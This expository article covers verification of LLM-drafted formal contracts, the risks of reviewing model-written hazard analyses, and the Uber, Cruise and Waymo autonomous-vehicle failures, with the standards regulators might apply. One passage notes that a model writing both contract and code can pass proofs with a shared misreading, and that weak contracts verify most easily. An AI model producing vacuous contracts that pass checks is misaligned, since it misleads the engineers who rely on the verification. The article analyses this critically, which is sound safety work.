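Engineers at Collins Aerospace proposed dividing the work between a language model and formal tools in the presentation *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, May 2026). The language model turns English requirements into contracts, which are formal statements of what each component may assume and must guarantee. The formal tools then check the contracts and the code, and return any failure to the model for a limited number of repairs.

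The model follows explicit translation rules. "If X, then the output shall be Y" becomes a case that assumes X and guarantees Y, with a reference to the page the requirement came from. For a requirement that something "shall not be changed", the contract needs a variable that stores the previous value. The engineers derive these rules from an example that has already passed verification, and keep a rule only if enough of the contracts it produces can be verified within a set budget.

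They tested this on the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies, a standard teaching example with 37 pages of documentation. Without the rules, a coding model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series worked for more than half an hour without finishing a single block of contracts. With them, the system completed all its tasks, including more than 40 contracts. In another experiment, it repaired about 17 code errors and passed every check in under 20 minutes.

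These are the company's own results on one small system with no learned component. According to the recordings, the version without the rules used GPT 5.1 Max and the version with them used GPT 5.2 Max, so the newer model may account for part of the improvement. As in the ChatGPT trial, though, the model did much better when something checked its work at each step.

An emergency brake shows which mistakes in a draft such tools can find.

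| Mistake | Example | Can formal tools find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One requirement applies the brakes when a pedestrian is less than four seconds away, and another releases them while the driver accelerates | Yes, because both conditions can be true at once |
| Gap | No requirement covers a radar that returns no reading | Yes, if engineers ask the tool to check that every input is covered |
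| Ambiguity | "Brake when a pedestrian is close" | Partly: a formula needs a number, but the model may invent one |
| Wrong number | Four seconds is too early and causes unnecessary braking | No |
| Missing hazard | Nobody considered the car following close behind | No |
| Wrong wish | "Start braking before the collision", which a car satisfies by braking a centimetre before impact | No |

The last three would pass every check, because the tools compare the formulas with each other and with the code but can't compare them with the road or with what pedestrians expect.

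When the same model writes both the contract and the code, it may also carry the same misreading of the English into both, and the proof would still succeed. Weak contracts are also the easiest to verify. For example, any program satisfies a contract that guarantees only that the brake is either on or off. Judging translation rules partly by whether their contracts pass could therefore favour contracts that guarantee too little.

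Tahat and colleagues want contracts that people can inspect, and consider it folly to generate code that its developers don't understand. But however quickly the model writes contracts, people need time to inspect them. At the rate Mavridou and colleagues confirmed the meaning of the RTX formulas, 40 contracts would take nearly 60 hours to discuss.

### Reviewing a plausible draft

Language models are easiest to justify for work that nobody would otherwise do. Nobody in the air-taxi project analysed the causes of the 207 lower-ranked actions, such as leaving passengers without safety instructions. If a model drafted causes for all of them, the experts would have some to examine even if half were nonsense. A model could also suggest which of several hundred requirements are duplicates, provided that somebody confirms each merger.

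The argument against having a model write the first draft is that reviewers may miss its omissions and errors. Suppose a system has 50 unsafe control actions, and a model lists 40 of them along with 10 that are wrong. A careful reviewer deletes the 10 wrong entries. The remaining entries are all correct and the document looks thorough, but nothing in it shows that ten unsafe control actions are missing. A less careful reviewer, with hundreds of fluent and correctly formatted entries to read, may accept the wrong ones too.

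Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat the drafting tool as a safety-relevant system and apply STPA to it. The controllers in their analysis include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards they found include a report released with unresolved validation errors and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. Each hazard leads to a constraint on the tool. These constraints make a draft traceable but don't guarantee that it is complete, even if it is fully logged.

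Teams can reduce the danger by having experts write their own list before they see the model's. The draft then cannot narrow their thinking, and the overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed, as it did for STPA and failure mode analysis. Teams can also test their reviewers by removing ten known unsafe control actions from a draft, adding ten false ones and counting how many of each the reviewers notice. If the reviewers catch nine of the false entries but restore only two of the missing ones, their approval is good evidence that the entries are correct but poor evidence that the list is complete.

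## Three road failures: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

A hazard missing from an analysis may go unnoticed until a vehicle encounters it on the road. People expected Uber's test car to brake for a woman crossing the street, Cruise's driverless taxi not to drive on with someone underneath it, and Waymo's taxis to wait for school buses. Official investigations and the companies' own filings show how the vehicles failed to meet each of these obvious expectations.

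### Uber: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

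| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Radar detects her about 350 feet away, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
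| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It then assumed behaviour typical of the new class, so a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had tracked continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that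 the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software around the classifier discarded the old positions by design, and an ordinary test could have exposed this. Engineers could have simulated an object crossing the road, changed its label halfway and checked whether its predicted path still entered the car's lane.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake. Otherwise it only slowed gently and left the operator to intervene. The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that, without the pause, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.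 If braking had also built up at the faster rate Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking earlier, when the software still predicted that she would stay out of its lane.

Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its operator training included dummies that crossed this way, operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to yield, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road. Uber made avoiding these pedestrians a task for the operator but never a requirement for the software.

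Uber had also weakened the operator as a safeguard. Five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one, it rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars, and the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's own behaviour and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the NTSB also cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so relying on one person to do this for hours was a hazard in itself.

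In hindsight, a HAZOP would plausibly have found the software problem. By applying the guide words "other than" and "late" to the classification, the team would have considered a pedestrian reported as a vehicle and then asked what the planner does with that label. An STPA that included the operator would have shown the missing alert. Both methods would have worked only if the team had followed the error into the path prediction instead of noting "operator intervenes" and ending the analysis there.

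The car had another safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency brake, but Uber had switched it off, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later kept the brake active, removed the pause, kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It reported that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation of one encounter whose details it already knew, but the changes address the failures in the timeline.

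### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

Unlike Uber's software, which lacked a requirement, Cruise's had a requirement to pull over that was sensible after some collisions and dangerous after others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

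Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced these events together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Moving out of the lane is reasonable after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in traffic can be hit from behind, and stranded Cruise cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

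The software classified this collision as a side impact. The laser scanners had a poor view of the area close to the car, but a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The engineering consultants Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of harm that ISO 21448 covers. The car stopped only because it detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

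Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In the filing, which NHTSA quotes, the company described a car that might pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the US.)

STPA suits this failure well because it considers when a command is unsafe. "Pull over" is unsafe while a person is under the car or touching it. The command also came too early, since the car was already moving when remote staff connected within five seconds. The resulting constraint, similar to what Koopman recommends, might be that after any collision the car shall not move until its sensors or a remote assistant have established where every nearby pedestrian is.

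Cruise staff described the chain of events in terms such as "insane hypothetical", and few analysts would have predicted that one car would throw a pedestrian into the path of another. But they only needed to consider the context "person under the car", however she got there, which is fairly obvious for a command that moves a car after a collision. This is hindsight, though, and a team under pressure to stop its cars blocking traffic might have listed the context and judged it too rare to matter.

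Cruise's own account emphasised the Nissan driver, who fled, and without whom the crash would not have happened. Koopman accepts this but argues that the car could have done better before the first impact too:

- It accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time.
- Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before it hit her, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.
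- When she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would have avoided her. Hard braking began only at impact.

California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with this. It would be hard to argue that speeding up towards someone was necessary for their safety, even though the law allows actions other than slowing down.

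The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the other commissioned report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It covers what the company told officials, not safety engineering. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise didn't mention the dragging because it intended to rely on the full video, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and Koopman worked from partly redacted documents, so both accounts rely on material from the company.

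### Waymo: driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo did not need a hazard analysis to discover this rule. Its cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had features to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classed a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction to the bus or to another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025,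 and of no collisions. It installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

The two rules conflicted, and nobody had made sure that waiting for the bus took precedence. If engineers had written both as formal requirements, a consistency check like FRET's could have exposed the conflict. In STPA terms, the car stopped waiting too soon. This too is hindsight, and the engineers are harder to fault here than in the other two cases. The conflicting feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so tests of earlier releases would not have shown the problem. A test of the new release would have caught it only if the test continued after the car stopped, until the bus retracted its arm.

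NHTSA had opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by the end of January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, months before the software release that Waymo blamed. If any of the nine happened before the release, they had another cause.

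One of the later incidents certainly involved a different problem. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly, then asked a remote assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix dealt with priorities inside the software, so it could not prevent this. An STPA that treated the assistant as a controller would have covered the case of a wrong answer. The incident also shows a risk in solving Cruise's problem by having a remote assistant approve each movement.

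Regulators have not settled whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo had completed the fix. The total number of these incidents is not public. The blog Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quotes the regulator's filing as referring only to "a large number" and "a majority".

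The fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, even if most came after November. About eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo links to the August release and the end of the fix's rollout, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the recall query. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, about 81 percent of them would have come after the fix. If the true share is 60 percent, the weekly rate fell by about two thirds. These estimates ignore changes in fleet size and in how closely people were watching, and replacing them would require the undisclosed count of violations.

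Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. The first event in Waymo's filing led to no citation, so the lack of citations is only weak evidence that the cars now wait for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Waymo declined a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

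NHTSA's query is not a finding of a defect. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents of 12 and 14 January and has not yet determined a probable cause.

### What crash rates can and cannot settle

Human drivers also pass school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than people are. That may be true, but Waymo has not published the number of violations per encounter needed to show it.

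Waymo's evidence on crashes is much better. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though the second figure could be anywhere from 39 to 99 percent. These differences are too large to dismiss just because the company produced the figures, and they matter more to public safety than any single failure.

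But the study covers too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, and it would take about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is no worse. The estimates for human drivers also depend on how analysts correct for unreported crashes. The data end in January 2025, seven months before the release that made cars drive past school buses, and an average over old software can't show what a new version will do. Even a current crash rate would not have revealed the school bus problem, because none of the reported passes ended in a collision.

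A collision on 23 January 2026 shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of human driver. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

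The model takes the speed of 17 mph as given. If the car had been going just under 16 mph and had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. A careful driver might well have gone slower past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the car was meant to behave there, including its speed.

### From a careful driver to a test

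British law uses that careful driver as its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already apply a similar test to people, whose driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this test after a crash, with all the facts available, but an engineer needs a numerical standard beforehand.

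International rules go a little further. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance includes a model of a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 to start braking, and then 0.6 to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

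The model was written for cars cutting in on motorways. Its result for the Cruise crash depends on when the 0.4 seconds begin, which the model does not specify.

| The driver starts to recognise the risk when | Time before impact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision | 4.8 s | Stops well short of her |
| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 s | Stops about 8 metres short |
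| She enters the car's lane | 0.78 s | Hits her before braking begins |

A regulator that chose the last row would call the first impact unpreventable, even though a computer that braked immediately would have avoided her. Under either of the other rows, the impact was preventable. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, somebody has to choose what to assume about other people's behavior. Uber had to decide whether a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is reasonably foreseeable, which is obviously the case on a route where operators routinely met such pedestrians.

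Under the British Act, a vehicle travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, but someone has to decide how low that is. For school buses, a regulator could require a car to stay stationary until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in, and allow at most one violation in 10,000 encounters. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

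Waymo reports thousands of encounters with school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, its fleet could collect that evidence in ten weeks if it recorded every encounter instead of counting citations. The same limit would permit about one illegal pass every three weeks, which regulators would have to defend to the parents of the children on the bus.
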